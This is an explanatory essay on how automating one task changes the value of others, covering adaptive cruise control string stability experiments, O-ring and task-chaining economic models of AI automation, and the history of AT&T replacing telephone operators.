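They then checked the result for one of the car models by driving eight cars in a line. Seven identical cars, each set to its shortest following distance, followed a computer-controlled leader at 50 mph, and the leader slowed quickly to 44. Every car braked harder than the one ahead. The last fell below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its ACC works, so the ACC switched off and the driver had to take over mid-slowdown. The drop in speed had grown by 19 mph, from 6 mph to 25 mph, with each car amplifying it by about 23% on average. (Korbmacher and colleagues give 19 mph as the final size, but in the original it is the increase.) The fitted model had predicted a milder slowdown in which the last car's ACC would have stayed on, so the two-car tests had understated the problem.

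Real systems also respond to the difference in speed between the two cars, which the simplest model ignores. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, use a condition that includes this response. It comes down to

*k*₁*T*²/2 + *k*₂*T* > 1

where *k*₁ is the strength of the response to the gap and *k*₂ the strength of the response to the difference in speed. The values fitted to the seven models give between 0.15 and 0.45, even if one leaves out the delay in their sensors. These systems were not near misses. They responded far too gently for the distances they kept.

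Some disturbances still shrink in a string-unstable line of cars. Gunter, Janssen and their co-authors tested a 2015 luxury electric car, which was also string unstable, and found in simulation that moderately long lines of it would still damp some disturbances. In the simplest model, with τ = 1.0 and *T* = 1.5 seconds, swings that repeat more often than about every 11 seconds also shrink, and only slower ones grow.

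### People make waves too

Lines of human drivers are unstable too, so none of this shows that ACC makes traffic worse. In 2008 Yuki Sugiyama and his colleagues asked 22 people to drive around a circular track, evenly spaced at the start. There was no junction, bottleneck or accident, yet a stop-and-go wave formed and travelled backwards through the cars. Later experiments, including one with a line of 51 vehicles, repeated the result. Gunter and colleagues did not compare their cars with human drivers, and they warn that commercial ACC might amplify disturbances less than people do.

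If people cause the waves, changing how even one of them drives might calm the rest of the traffic. Stern, Cui and colleagues tested this in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre circular track. They told the drivers to follow as if in rush-hour traffic and to catch up whenever a gap opened, which kept them from smoothing the waves on purpose. Once a wave had formed, one car began to hold roughly the average speed of the traffic, letting the gap ahead grow and shrink instead of speeding up and braking with the car in front.

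In Experiment A, a computer held a speed set by the researchers. In Experiment B, a trained driver followed the same rule by hand, at a speed that an observer worked out from the previous lap. In Experiment C, a computer estimated the average speed from the car's own recent speeds. The table compares traffic in the first period when waves were present to traffic in the best period under control.

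| Change across all cars | A: computer, set speed | B: trained driver, set speed | C: computer, own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in speed | −81% | −50% | −55% |
| Fuel used per kilometre | −43% | −22% | −28% |
| Hard braking | −99% | −76% | −74% |
| Cars passing per hour | +14% | +10% | −3% |

Experiment B shows the most about what automation does, because a person calmed the wave too. The improvement therefore came from the way of driving, not from automating it. The machine in Experiment A did better than the person, but the waves in that run were larger to begin with and the two held different speeds, so the gap between the columns isn't a fair comparison of machine and driver.

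The result also depended on the speed chosen for the computer-controlled car, even with the same car, software and place in the line. In Experiment A the car worked best at 7.5 metres per second, almost exactly the average speed of the traffic. When the researchers raised its speed to 8, it kept catching up with the car in front and having to slow down, and a wave came back. The wave faded when they lowered the speed to 7.5 again, and returned when the driver took over the speed.

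A closed track makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The controlled car meets the same wave on every lap, nobody can change lanes, and there are only about 20 people for it to influence. On a real road, other drivers are also more likely to cut in when the gap is long.

### A hundred cars on an American highway

In November 2022, the CIRCLES project, a group of American universities and carmakers, tried the idea in open traffic with 100 modified cars from Nissan, Cadillac and Toyota on Interstate 24 near Nashville (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*). Each car had a controller that overrode its factory ACC. A central program, the Speed Planner, also sent the cars target speeds based on traffic further down the road.

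This did more than replace one element. A driver or an ordinary ACC system responds to the car in front, but these cars also received information about traffic they couldn't see. Delay was a problem here too, because the commercial traffic data reached the Speed Planner about three minutes late. The program had to estimate current conditions from this old data and from the speeds that the 100 cars reported every second.

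The group also chose its controllers by a different standard from a carmaker's. It compared two versions of the planner and 12 vehicle controllers in simulations of stop-and-go waves, a bottleneck and free-flowing traffic. It judged them by how much fuel all the vehicles used, how many got through and how fast they travelled, so a controller that gave its own passengers a smooth ride but held up everyone behind would have done badly.

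*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports on one of the 100 cars, a Toyota RAV4 that passed through a wave during the morning rush on 16 November. Cameras along the road recorded the surrounding traffic. The variance of speed, a measure of how much speeds differ, was 19.6 m²/s² among cars up to 1.4 kilometres ahead of the Toyota and 9.4 m²/s² among cars up to 400 metres behind it, a drop of 52%. The wave continued through the same stretch of road two lanes over, where there was no controlled car, so it is less likely that the wave was dying out anyway.

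But swings in speed began to reappear about 600 metres behind the Toyota. Across all the cars up to a kilometre behind, the variance was only 22% lower than ahead, and across those up to 1.4 kilometres behind, it was 5% higher. Presumably the drivers further back were making new waves. Because this is one car and one wave, it shows that a single car can calm real traffic near it, but not how often or how reliably it will. Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES*, the project's own summary, concludes more broadly that automating about 5% of the traffic can smooth such waves. Hayat and colleagues had expected the cars to make up only 1 to 3% of the traffic around them, or one for every 30 to 100 human drivers.

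The Toyota's controller also had a weakness that no diagram would have shown. On a hill or a bend, its radar could lose the car in front. If the software then kept using that car's last recorded speed, it could set the target speed too low. The Toyota would fall behind until the gap was too long for the radar to detect the car again, which would keep the target low. The researchers fixed this by making the software gradually increase its estimate of the gap whenever the signal disappeared, so that the Toyota sped up until the radar detected the car ahead.

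The driver also had to take over at times. The machine disengaged when another driver cut in closely or the car ahead braked very hard. The Toyota's driver then had to restore a suitable gap manually before switching it back on, which was possible only above 20 mph. In slower traffic, the driver carried out the computer's commands manually while a researcher in the passenger seat watched the screen.

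### Why the tests disagree

Korbmacher and colleagues review simulations, track tests and road tests that seem to contradict each other. In one simulation, equipping 20% of cars with a particular kind of ACC removed almost all congestion. On public roads in 2019, lines of more than three or four ACC cars became too unstable to drive safely.

They explain that string stability depends heavily on the time gap and the response time. Researchers who simulate ACC can choose values that make a line of cars stable, but manufacturers choose slow responses to make the ride smooth and comfortable. In Swedish tests published in 2020, five commercial cars took between 1.7 and 2.5 seconds to react. If we treat those times as τ in the simplest model, which is only a rough comparison, the cars would need time gaps of 3.4 to 5 seconds to be string stable. The international standard for ACC specifies gaps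 between 0.8 and 2.2 seconds.

This accounts for most of the disagreement, but not all of it. The review describes the controlled car in Stern and colleagues' experiment as using ACC with a long time gap, but its controllers were instead built to hold the traffic's average speed. One large collection of test data suggests that long gap settings make commercial systems stable, whereas Gunter and colleagues found all seven of their models unstable even at the longest setting. Korbmacher and colleagues also conclude that commercial ACC often does worse than human drivers, a comparison Gunter and colleagues had left open. That seems plausible for cars that take two seconds to react, but it doesn't apply to automating the task in general, since the machine in Stern and colleagues' Experiment A did the same job and left the traffic far calmer than 21 people had.

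Changing the connections between cars can stabilise a line without long gaps. In cooperative ACC, each car sends the others data by radio about what it is doing, so a car can begin to brake before its own radar has registered a shrinking gap. In 2014 the engineers Vicente Milanés and Steven Shladover compared ordinary and cooperative ACC in the same four cars, and found that the line was string unstable with ordinary ACC but stable with the radio link.

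## How does automating one task change the value of the others?

Tasks in a workplace affect each other through timing, as cars in a line do, but also through quality, because bad work on one task can waste careful work on another. Economists call tasks complementary if doing one better raises the value of doing the others well. Estimating the gain from automation by multiplying the share of tasks automated by the saving on each ignores this link. Several economic models include it, and in all of them the best way to handle one task depends on who or what does the others.

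### When every step has to go right

The economist Michael Kremer published the best-known model of complementary tasks in 1993. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A product needs *n* tasks, each with a quality *q* between 0 and 1, and the qualities multiply:

output = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

When output is the product of task qualities, ten tasks with a quality of 0.9 each give an output of 0.35, while ten with a quality of 0.99 give 0.90. A machine that raises one of ten tasks from 0.9 to 1 increases output by 0.039 if the other nine are at 0.9, and by 0.091 if they are at 0.99. The machine is therefore worth more than twice as much when people do the other tasks well. If output were the average of the ten qualities, the machine would add 0.01 in either case.

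In a 2015 passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), the economist David Autor argues that most work needs several quite different inputs, and that improving one doesn't remove the need for the others. So when a machine makes some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the steps that people still perform become more valuable.

Automating one person's task can also change the value of another person's work. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) extends Kremer's model so that each worker performs two tasks and the firm's output is the product of its workers' outputs. In this model, a tool that helps one loan officer raises the value of a colleague's work, even if the colleague doesn't use it.

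Multiplying all the tasks together is a strong assumption. A loan that goes to the wrong account is a failure however well the officer judged the risk, but a clumsily worded letter does the lender very little harm. Most jobs probably include both kinds of task, so multiplying them all overstates how much they depend on each other.

### What the worker does with the time saved

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. If the firm gives one task to a machine, which does it at a fixed quality, the worker spends the freed time on the remaining tasks and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

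An essay by aleximas, *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the mathematics. If the worker spends *t* hours on a task, its quality is *a* × *t*, where *a* is the worker's productivity and is the same for every task. A worker with *h* hours and *n* tasks does best to spend *h*/*n* hours on each, so output is (*ah*/*n*)^*n*. If machines of quality θ take over *k* of the tasks, output becomes

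θ^*k* × (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))^(*n* − *k*)

When *a* and *h* both equal 1, the quality of a task is the share of the day the worker gives it. For example, a loan officer might divide the day equally between checking documents, estimating risk and explaining the terms to applicants. Output is then ⅓ × ⅓ × ⅓, or about 0.037. If a machine of quality 0.30 takes over the risk estimates, it does them slightly worse than the officer, whose quality was 0.33, but the officer now has half the day for each of the other two tasks. Output roughly doubles, to 0.30 × ½ × ½ = 0.075.

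The machine could be a good deal worse and still help. Comparing output before and after, automation raises it if

θ > (*ah*/*n*) × ((*n* − *k*)/*n*)^((*n* − *k*)/*k*)

The first factor, *ah*/*n*, is the quality the worker achieved before automation. When a machine takes over one of three tasks, the second factor is 4/9, so the machine needs to be only 44% as good as the worker was at that task.

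### Why a firm may want two machines or none

The value of automating a task also depends on which others the firm has already automated. This table continues the example with a poor machine and a good one:

| Tasks automated | Worker's time on each remaining task | Output, machine quality 0.30 | Output, machine quality 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One third | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| One | One half | 0.075 | 0.225 |
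| Two | All of it | 0.090 | 0.810 |
| Three | No worker | 0.027 | 0.729 |

The first good machine adds 0.188 to output, and the second adds 0.585. A manager who assessed each task separately, with the other two still done by hand, would value each machine at 0.188. With poor machines, the gain falls from 0.038 for the first to 0.015 for the second.

Suppose each machine rents for 0.25, in the same units as output, and the worker's pay stays the same. One machine alone never covers its rent, because even a perfect one would raise output by only 0.213, from 0.037 to 0.25. Two machines cover their combined rent once their quality passes about 0.73. So as machines gradually improve, this firm uses none for a long time and then adopts two at once. Gans and Goldfarb conclude more generally that adoption can come in bundles even when the technology improves smoothly. A firm that tried one machine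 and gave up after losing money would have learned little about what two could do.

Learning can produce a similar jump. *Workflows and Automation* (Trammell, 2026) considers workers who keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, because practice at those tasks makes them better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in a related group adds little to output, and automating the rest adds more. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) considers learning by machines, where data from one task can improve their work on another.

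### What happens to pay and jobs

Partial automation can also make the worker more valuable. With two good machines, the example firm produces 0.81 and pays 0.50 in rent, leaving 0.31 for the worker and the firm to share, up from 0.037 before automation. The firm can't profitably replace the worker with a third machine, because three machines would produce 0.729 and cost 0.75. Labour income can therefore rise, as Gans and Goldfarb point out. The worker's share of the 0.31 depends on how easily the firm could hire someone else.

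Cheaper machines don't always help the worker further. If the rent falls to 0.20, the firm with the worker and two machines has 0.41 left after paying for the machines. But three machines with no worker would now leave it 0.129. The firm would therefore pay the worker at most the difference, 0.281, which is less than before. In *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), Gans similarly warns that once full automation becomes credible, a worker may contribute more than ever while the firm's alternative to employing that worker also improves.

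Gans was responding to a remark by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. A lawyer freed from reviewing documents might have more time for strategy, and better, cheaper advice might attract more clients. Or the lawyer's firm might have the same amount of work and need fewer lawyers.

Customer demand partly determines which of these happens. In an example from the aleximas essay, ten workers each make one calculator a day, and then each becomes able to make ten a day. If customers still want about ten calculators a day, the firm needs one worker. If the lower price makes them buy more than ten times as many, the firm needs more workers than before. The O-ring model explains why one worker becomes more productive, but it can't determine how many workers the firm will employ.

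The number of tasks in the job matters as well. A firm saves a whole wage only when it automates the last task, so it has more reason to invest in automating that task than the first of twenty. For this reason the essay is more pessimistic about long-haul truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving, than about management consultants, even though consultants score higher on standard measures of exposure to AI. A reader commented below the essay that consultants may become more valuable as machines take over their tasks one by one, then lose the job all at once when a machine can do the last.

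Gans and Goldfarb criticise those exposure measures for adding up the risk to each task as if the tasks were independent, which overstates displacement when tasks are complementary. Their criticism of the arithmetic is sound. But a measure that overstates job losses in law may still understate them in trucking, so correcting for complementarity doesn't reduce the predicted losses in every occupation.

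### When more time doesn't mean better work

The focus mechanism depends on the generous assumption that doubling the hours spent on a task doubles its quality. An officer who has read an application carefully won't judge it twice as well by reading it for twice as long. If quality rises only with the square root of time, the machine in the three-task example has to be at least 67% as good as the worker to raise output, compared with 44% before. If extra time doesn't help at all, the machine has to be at least as good as the worker, and the case for using it depends only on its own performance and price.

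In this model, the machine also takes none of the worker's attention, but in practice somebody may have to look after it. Output in the example returns to its original level if checking the machine takes 30% of the officer's day, slightly less than the third that the task used to take. A lender that measured only the hours spent on risk estimates would see a small saving, even though output was no higher than before automation.

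Workers may not put the freed time into the remaining tasks, either. If the officer in the example rests for a third of the day, output is 0.30 × ⅓ × ⅓ = 0.033, which is lower than when the task was done by hand. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) estimates from a survey that the time saved by generative AI let its users spend 1.3 percentage points more of their working time on leisure. That is good for the workers, but it doesn't appear in ordinary productivity figures. In the same survey, about 70% of the time a typical user saved came from a single task.

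Workers may also spend time on what is, for the firm, the wrong task. In *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, Gans studies O-ring jobs in which an hourly contract can require a minimum amount of time on each task but can't stop workers from adding more to the tasks they enjoy. This gives the firm another reason to automate an enjoyable task, because doing so stops workers from spending too long on it. Two jobs can then look identical in payroll records but differ in hours worked and in what the worker does.

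Effort also isn't always easy to move between tasks. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) observes that most economic models let workers shift effort between tasks without loss, and that very few models of bundled tasks limit this. An officer who no longer spends the morning estimating risk may not be able to use that time to explain terms to applicants who are available only in the evening.

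Complementarity can even come from what the employer doesn't know. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2025) models a firm whose managers don't know which tasks its workers prefer. When this information gap is small, automating one task makes the others cheaper to get done, and the tasks act as substitutes. When it is large, they can become complements, even though a diagram of the work would look the same in both cases.

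Gans and Goldfarb's model also holds fixed which tasks belong to the job. Gans gives the example of a radiologist who reads images and consults with physicians, while a separate technical employee handles quality assurance. If AI reads the images, the hospital could combine the consulting with oversight of the software in one job, or give each to a specialist. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), he finds that AI can change how tasks are grouped into jobs without automating any of them, if it reduces how much context people lose when they pass work to each other.

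### One check for several steps

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, link tasks through human checking of AI output, which Gans and Goldfarb leave out. They treat production as a fixed sequence of required steps. A person can do a step by hand or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several consecutive steps, called a *chain*, feeding each result into the next, while a person checks only the last result. If that result fails, the AI repeats the whole chain.

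If one round of prompting and checking takes *c* minutes and the AI's success rates on the steps are *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, the expected time for a chain is

*c*/(*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … )

The success rates multiply because the whole chain fails if one step fails, as in Kremer's model. Dividing by their product accounts for the average number of attempts needed.

Take three steps and a check that costs 5 minutes. The AI succeeds at the first and third steps 80% of the time, and a person would need 10 minutes for each of them. At the middle step it succeeds 90% of the time, but a person can do that step in 1 minute. Giving each step to whoever does it faster means AI, person, AI:

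5/0.8 + 1 + 5/0.8 = 6.25 + 1 + 6.25 = 13.5 minutes

If the AI does all three, the chain succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.576, and the expected time is 5/0.576 = 8.7 minutes.

The person is much better at the middle step, since just checking the AI's version would take five times as long as doing it. But when the person does it, the work has to stop there, and the AI's first step needs a separate check. Handing the middle step to the AI avoids that check, which saves more time than the AI's extra failures add. In this example, the handover is worthwhile as long as the AI succeeds at the middle step more than about 58% of the time. The Fitts list, which assigns each task to whichever of the person or the machine is better at it, would wrongly leave the middle step with the person.

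Demirer and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the AI succeeds at the middle step only 30% of the time. The first step takes a person 25 units of time. The AI nearly always gets it right, but checking its work on that step separately would take just as long. If the AI also does the middle step, the firm can have it do all three in a chain and check only the result of the third, which is quick. The three steps then take 15.6 units, compared with 35.4 if each is assigned separately to the person or the AI, whichever does it better.

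### The order of the work matters

In this model, two workflows with the same steps in a different order can make very different use of AI. Demirer and colleagues take two hard steps, at which the AI succeeds 30% of the time, and two easy ones, at which it succeeds 70% of the time. A person needs 6 units of time to do a hard step, 8 to do an easy one, and 6 to check an easy one done by AI. If hard and easy steps alternate, no chain of AI steps saves time, and a single easy step done by AI would take 6/0.7 = 8.6 units, so the firm does everything by hand in 28 units. If the two easy steps are consecutive, AI can do both with one check, which takes 6/0.49 = 12.2 units instead of 16 and reduces the total to 24.2.

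The model also produces sudden changes like those in the O-ring model, but for a different reason. In one example with a hard step and an easy one, doing both by hand costs 14. Demirer and colleagues rate the AI's quality from 0 to 1, and below 0.5 the firm doesn't use it. From 0.5 to about 0.92, the AI does only the easy step, and the cost gradually falls to a little over 10. Above 0.92, the firm chains the two steps, and the small improvement from 0.92 to 1 brings the cost down to 4. A manager who judged the AI by its results at 0.9 would have underestimated how much the next version could save.

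The time saved in all these examples depends on a check of the whole chain taking no longer than a check of its last step alone. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and argue that chaining still helps if the extra checking takes less time than the added step would take on its own. In the example with the 5-minute check, the advantage disappears if checking three steps' work takes about 7.8 minutes. The check also has to catch every failure, and each new attempt has to be as likely to succeed as the first. If the AI misread an applicant's income because the form was ambiguous, it may well misread it again.

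The chain changes the person's role even though every step remains. The person who used to do the middle step now sees only the final output, because the automated steps run "entirely beneath their awareness", as Demirer and colleagues put it. In the longer run the firm can also redraw jobs, but the model yields no definite prediction about how. AI reduces the skill that a broad job requires, which favours combining tasks, but it can also make it easier for people to hand work to each other, which favours splitting them.

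### Do people use AI in chains?

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions on two sets of data. The first, O*NET, is a US government database of about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations. Human raters had judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes, and Anthropic had matched millions of conversations with its chatbot Claude to the tasks people used it for. O*NET doesn't record task order, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-5-mini, put each occupation's tasks in a sensible order.

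The second set comes from the American Productivity & Quality Center, whose members documented 525 groups of business activities, such as procurement, in the order people perform them. The set has 13,482 steps but no information about AI, so the researchers gave each step the labels of the O*NET task with the closest description, if the match was close enough.

| Prediction | O*NET occupations | Documented business processes |
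|---|---|---|
| Steps done with AI come in runs | Average run of 1.45 steps, longer than chance | Average run of 1.16 steps, longer than chance |
| A step is more likely to involve AI if its neighbour does | 4 to 6 percentage points more likely | Not tested (too few similar steps) |
| If the steps suited to AI are scattered, people use AI for fewer of them | No clear effect (−0.01 to −0.09) | Clear effect (−0.26 to −0.35) |

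To check whether the first test's result could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the steps 1,000 times within each workflow and 1,000 times between similar workflows. The real runs were longer than the shuffled ones, but they averaged only 1.45 steps, so most were a single step and long chains were rare.

The second test compared 10,708 tasks of similar kinds that appear in different occupations. Without further controls, a task was about 11 percentage points more likely to involve AI for each immediate neighbour that did. Comparing tasks within the same family of occupations or the same kind of activity roughly halved this figure. The remainder is still sizeable, given that people used AI for only 13% of O*NET tasks. Whether tasks two steps away involved AI made no difference, as one would expect if most chains are short.

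The figures for the third test are in standard deviations and control for the share of steps suited to AI. The model does poorly on O*NET and well on the business processes. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the order of the steps, which a language model guessed for O*NET and practitioners recorded for the business processes. A June 2026 summary lists the effect of scattering among the paper's supported predictions without mentioning this difference between the two datasets.

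The guessed order is a weakness in the first two tests too. A language model might put tasks next to each other because their descriptions are similar, and AI might be good at both for the same reason. The steps would then cluster even if nobody chained them. The researchers tried ten other prompts, dropped rarely performed tasks, and found that their method largely recovered the known order of the business processes and of eight logs of real work. These checks make an arbitrary order less likely, but tasks that really do follow each other may still cluster because they are alike.

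Using the documented processes avoids guessing the order of steps, but it introduces a similar problem. If two neighbouring steps have similar descriptions, the matching may assign both to the same O*NET task, and they will appear as a run. The data on Claude also can't show whether somebody checked the work after each step or only at the end, a distinction central to the theory. Demirer and colleagues describe the results as associations, not causal effects. The results fit the chaining model, but they would also fit a simpler one in which AI is useful for certain kinds of work that tend to occur together.

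### Cheaper predictions and the value of judgement

A credit score predicts whether someone will repay, but the lender still has to work out how bad a default would be and how much risk to accept in return for more business. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb treat recent AI as a fall in the cost of prediction and ask which human work becomes more valuable as a result. In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (2019), they define judgement as working out the payoff in each situation that might arise. This takes thought and effort.

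Suppose 20% of a lender's borrowers will fall behind. Offering them an easier repayment plan from the start would save the lender $500 in half of these cases and cost it $500 in the other half. A loan officer can tell which by thinking the case through. The plan makes no difference for everyone else. If nobody can predict who will fall behind, thinking through one application is worth 0.20 × 0.50 × $500 = $50 on average. If a score identifies these borrowers perfectly, thinking through one of their applications is worth 0.50 × $500 = $250. If the officer's judgement costs $100 per case, it is worth paying for only when the lender has the score.

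Agrawal and colleagues note that the score and the officers' judgement are complements only up to a point. If thinking a case through cost $300, the lender wouldn't pay for it even with a perfect score. A score can also make each judgement more valuable while reducing the number of judgements made. If thinking a case through cost $40, officers would do it for every application without a score, but for only one in five with a score. The lender might then need fewer officers.

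Better prediction may also let the lender automate the decision. If someone can work out in advance which borrowers the plan would help, software can apply a rule, and people use their judgement to write that rule instead of deciding each case. In a complicated business, there are too many possible situations for anyone to work out the payoff for each beforehand. Agrawal and colleagues find that in such a business, the effect of better prediction on the importance of judgement depends heavily on whether the improvement makes automated decisions possible.

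This way of dividing up a decision assumes that machines predict and people judge, which is less obvious for AI that can also propose what to do or carry out the work. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), by the same three economists, considers tools that replace people's skill at carrying out a task. Whether such a tool complements judgement depends on the type of tool. So human judgement doesn't necessarily become more valuable when a machine takes over some of the thinking.

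### When a better decision disrupts the rest of the firm

The models so far concern steps within one job or piece of work, but decisions in different departments can also depend on each other. In *Artificial intelligence adoption and system-wide change*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024) argue that AI can cause trouble between departments because it predicts well. A department with poor forecasts tends to do the same thing every time. With good forecasts, it adapts to circumstances, which can cause problems for other departments that may have relied on it to stay the same.

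A hypothetical lender should ideally make 80 new loans in half of all months and 120 in the other half. Each loan above or below the ideal number costs it $100. The approval desk can't tell the months apart, so it makes 100 loans every month and loses $2,000. The finance department therefore raises enough money in advance for exactly 100 loans. Then the desk gets an AI system that predicts the ideal number perfectly. The desk's losses disappear, but finance still raises money for 100 loans, which is now 20 too many or too few every month. If the surplus or shortfall costs $150 per loan, the desk's better decisions increase the firm's losses from $2,000 to $3,000 a month.

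The firm could make the departments less dependent on each other, for instance by letting finance keep a reserve. Agrawal and colleagues call this modularity, and they find that it makes AI easier to adopt but loses some of the benefit of coordinating decisions. In the example, a reserve is worthwhile only if it costs less than the $2,000 that the prediction saves. Alternatively, the desk could pass its prediction to finance early enough for finance to raise the right amount. This would benefit both departments but add a new connection between them.

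According to ZEW's *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a lecture on the model, the model represents AI as better prediction of things outside the firm. It therefore fits a lender whose software forecasts demand better than it fits one whose software copies its officers' decisions more cheaply. A machine that made the desk more consistent might even help finance. Before the change, the finance department needs to know how much the desk's decisions will vary, and it can't learn that from the new system's accuracy.

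## Do organisations gain from automating one step alone?

Organisations often gain less than they expected from automating one step, and some lose money at first, because they had arranged the rest of the work around the people who used to do that step. The American telephone company AT&T took most of a century to replace its operators with machines, even though it seemed to have every advantage.

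### Ninety years to replace the operator

By the 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and more than half its workers were telephone operators. They connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, a task called call switching. Almon Strowger invented a machine for this in 1889, but AT&T did not install its first dial telephones until 1919 or replace its last local operators until 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, ask why AT&T took so long when it had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and had studied the machines for years.

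AT&T waited partly because the early machines weren't good enough. When it tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s, the equipment neither saved much money nor improved the service. The machines didn't match operators for speed and accuracy until the late 1910s, and by then the operators were struggling to keep up. A network with *n* subscribers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, so one with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion. In 1917 AT&T began advising its regional companies to install the machines in large cities. Its engineers expected to need 70 to 80% fewer operators.

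The company also had to change everything else that depended on the operators, though a diagram of a single call would show a difference only in the switching. The operator who answered a call timed it, wrote the ticket for the bill and helped callers who were having trouble. Callers asked for a number by the name of the local exchange followed by four digits, but the dial had only numbers. AT&T matched letters to the numbers so that callers could dial the exchange in three turns. It also had to issue new handsets and directories, teach the public to dial, rewire its exchanges and find new ways to handle emergency calls. Its accounts changed too, because wages had varied with the number of calls and the cost of machines didn't, and regulators had to approve any change in prices.

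Feigenbaum and Gross used old newspapers and company records to find out when each city changed to dial telephones. They then compared telephone employment before and after the change with employment in cities that still had manual switching. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of operators fell by nearly half, and total telephone employment fell by about 30%. That is well short of the engineers' forecast, though the forecast was for large cities. The companies employed more clerks and mechanics, fewer electricians and more electrical engineers. They also employed slightly more managers, each of whom supervised fewer people. The operators who remained were older on average, probably because the calls left to them were harder. (Later generations of young women were no less likely to have a job, according to *Answering the Call of Automation*, because clerical and service work grew.)

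These links between tasks help to explain why AT&T waited thirty years to start automating, but they explain less of the sixty years it then took to finish. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute that slow spread to differences in the size of the exchanges. If the cost of manual switching grows with the number of possible connections, an exchange with ten times as many subscribers saves about a hundred times as much by automating. By 1940 at least part of the network was automatic in 98% of the 50 largest cities in their sample, but in only 7% of those outside the largest 500. Catalina, with about 2,000 inhabitants, had little to gain from automating. Small exchanges would have waited even if call switching had not been linked to other tasks.

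American regulation is an unlikely cause of AT&T's delay, because Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to replace its manual exchanges with automatic ones, and Australia took from 1912 to 1991. A lack of competition could still be a cause, since state postal services ran the telephones in both countries. A handful of small independent American companies adopted Strowger's machines before AT&T did, mostly in rural places where it was hard to staff a switchboard all night. They had less to rearrange, and the machine gave their customers a service that the operators couldn't.

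### Startups that saw how others had reorganised

AT&T changed its machines and the surrounding work together, so its history can't show how much it gained from each. Kim, Kim and Koning's *Mapping AI into Production* (2026) comes closer to separating these gains, with a field experiment on 515 startups. The startups were in a three-month online programme at the business school INSEAD, and the median team had four people. All received about $25,000 worth of AI credits and tools and a three-hour weekly technical class. The researchers randomly assigned 255 startups to weekly workshops on how other firms had reorganised production around AI. The other 260 attended workshops on general entrepreneurship, such as how to identify customers and test ideas.

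Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* describes some of the firms that only the treated group studied. FazeShift collects payments that customers owe to businesses. Clerks usually do this in eight steps, copying information between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites. FazeShift automated the whole sequence and left people only the cases that the AI flagged. Gamma, which makes presentation software, used AI to detect how customers used the product and to generate new versions of it, so one product manager could do work that had taken a team. But somebody then had to design tests of whether the AI's versions were better.

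| Outcome | Treated startups compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Ways of using AI | 8.8 instead of 6.1 (44% more) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of gaining paying customers | 11 percentage points (18%) higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside capital they wanted | 39.5% less, or about $220,000 |
| Demand for labour | No change |

The revenue figure is the most impressive and needs the most caution. The gains were largest among the top tenth of startups by revenue, so a typical startup probably gained much less than the average, and another sample with a few more or fewer very successful startups could give quite a different figure. The trial's registration, Kim, Kim and Koning (2025), *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, lists revenue as a secondary outcome. The primary outcomes were the number of uses of AI, an index of the startup's progress, and whether it was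 still operating six months later.

The fall in demand for capital is statistically significant at the 5% level, but demand here means the investment founders expected to need, not what they spent. Ranger, one of the firms in the workshops, had put off raising money by selling its service first and automating the work later. Founders might have lowered their own estimates just because they had heard about Ranger.

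The trial also ran for only about ten weeks. Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* notes that the trial can't show whether the gains last, or whether an established company with more habits to change would see them. Thinking Aides' *The Mapping Problem* points out that the researchers counted completed tasks but didn't measure how well the startups did them.

A harder problem is working out what caused the gains. According to the registration, the workshops encouraged founders to use AI across the firm, build it into their products and rethink how they produced things. Treated startups might have earned more because they used AI for more things, because a product with AI in it was easier to sell, or because they reorganised their work.

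Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes the researchers' estimate that each additional use of AI raised revenue by about 26%. The estimate doesn't settle the question, because it assumes that the workshops affected revenue only through the number of uses. An extra 2.7 uses at 26% each compound to about 1.9 times the revenue, so the estimate attributes the whole difference in revenue to those uses. Clark also presents the result as showing that startups that adopt AI outperform those that don't, but the control group had AI too and found about six uses for it.

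No group in the experiment automated only one step, so it doesn't directly test the effect of automating one step alone. It does show that startups that had the tools and knew how to operate them still achieved much less than they could have. This fits an earlier experiment in which Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI adviser on WhatsApp and found no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. But that adviser ran on GPT-4, a much weaker model than today's, and it gave advice instead of doing the work.

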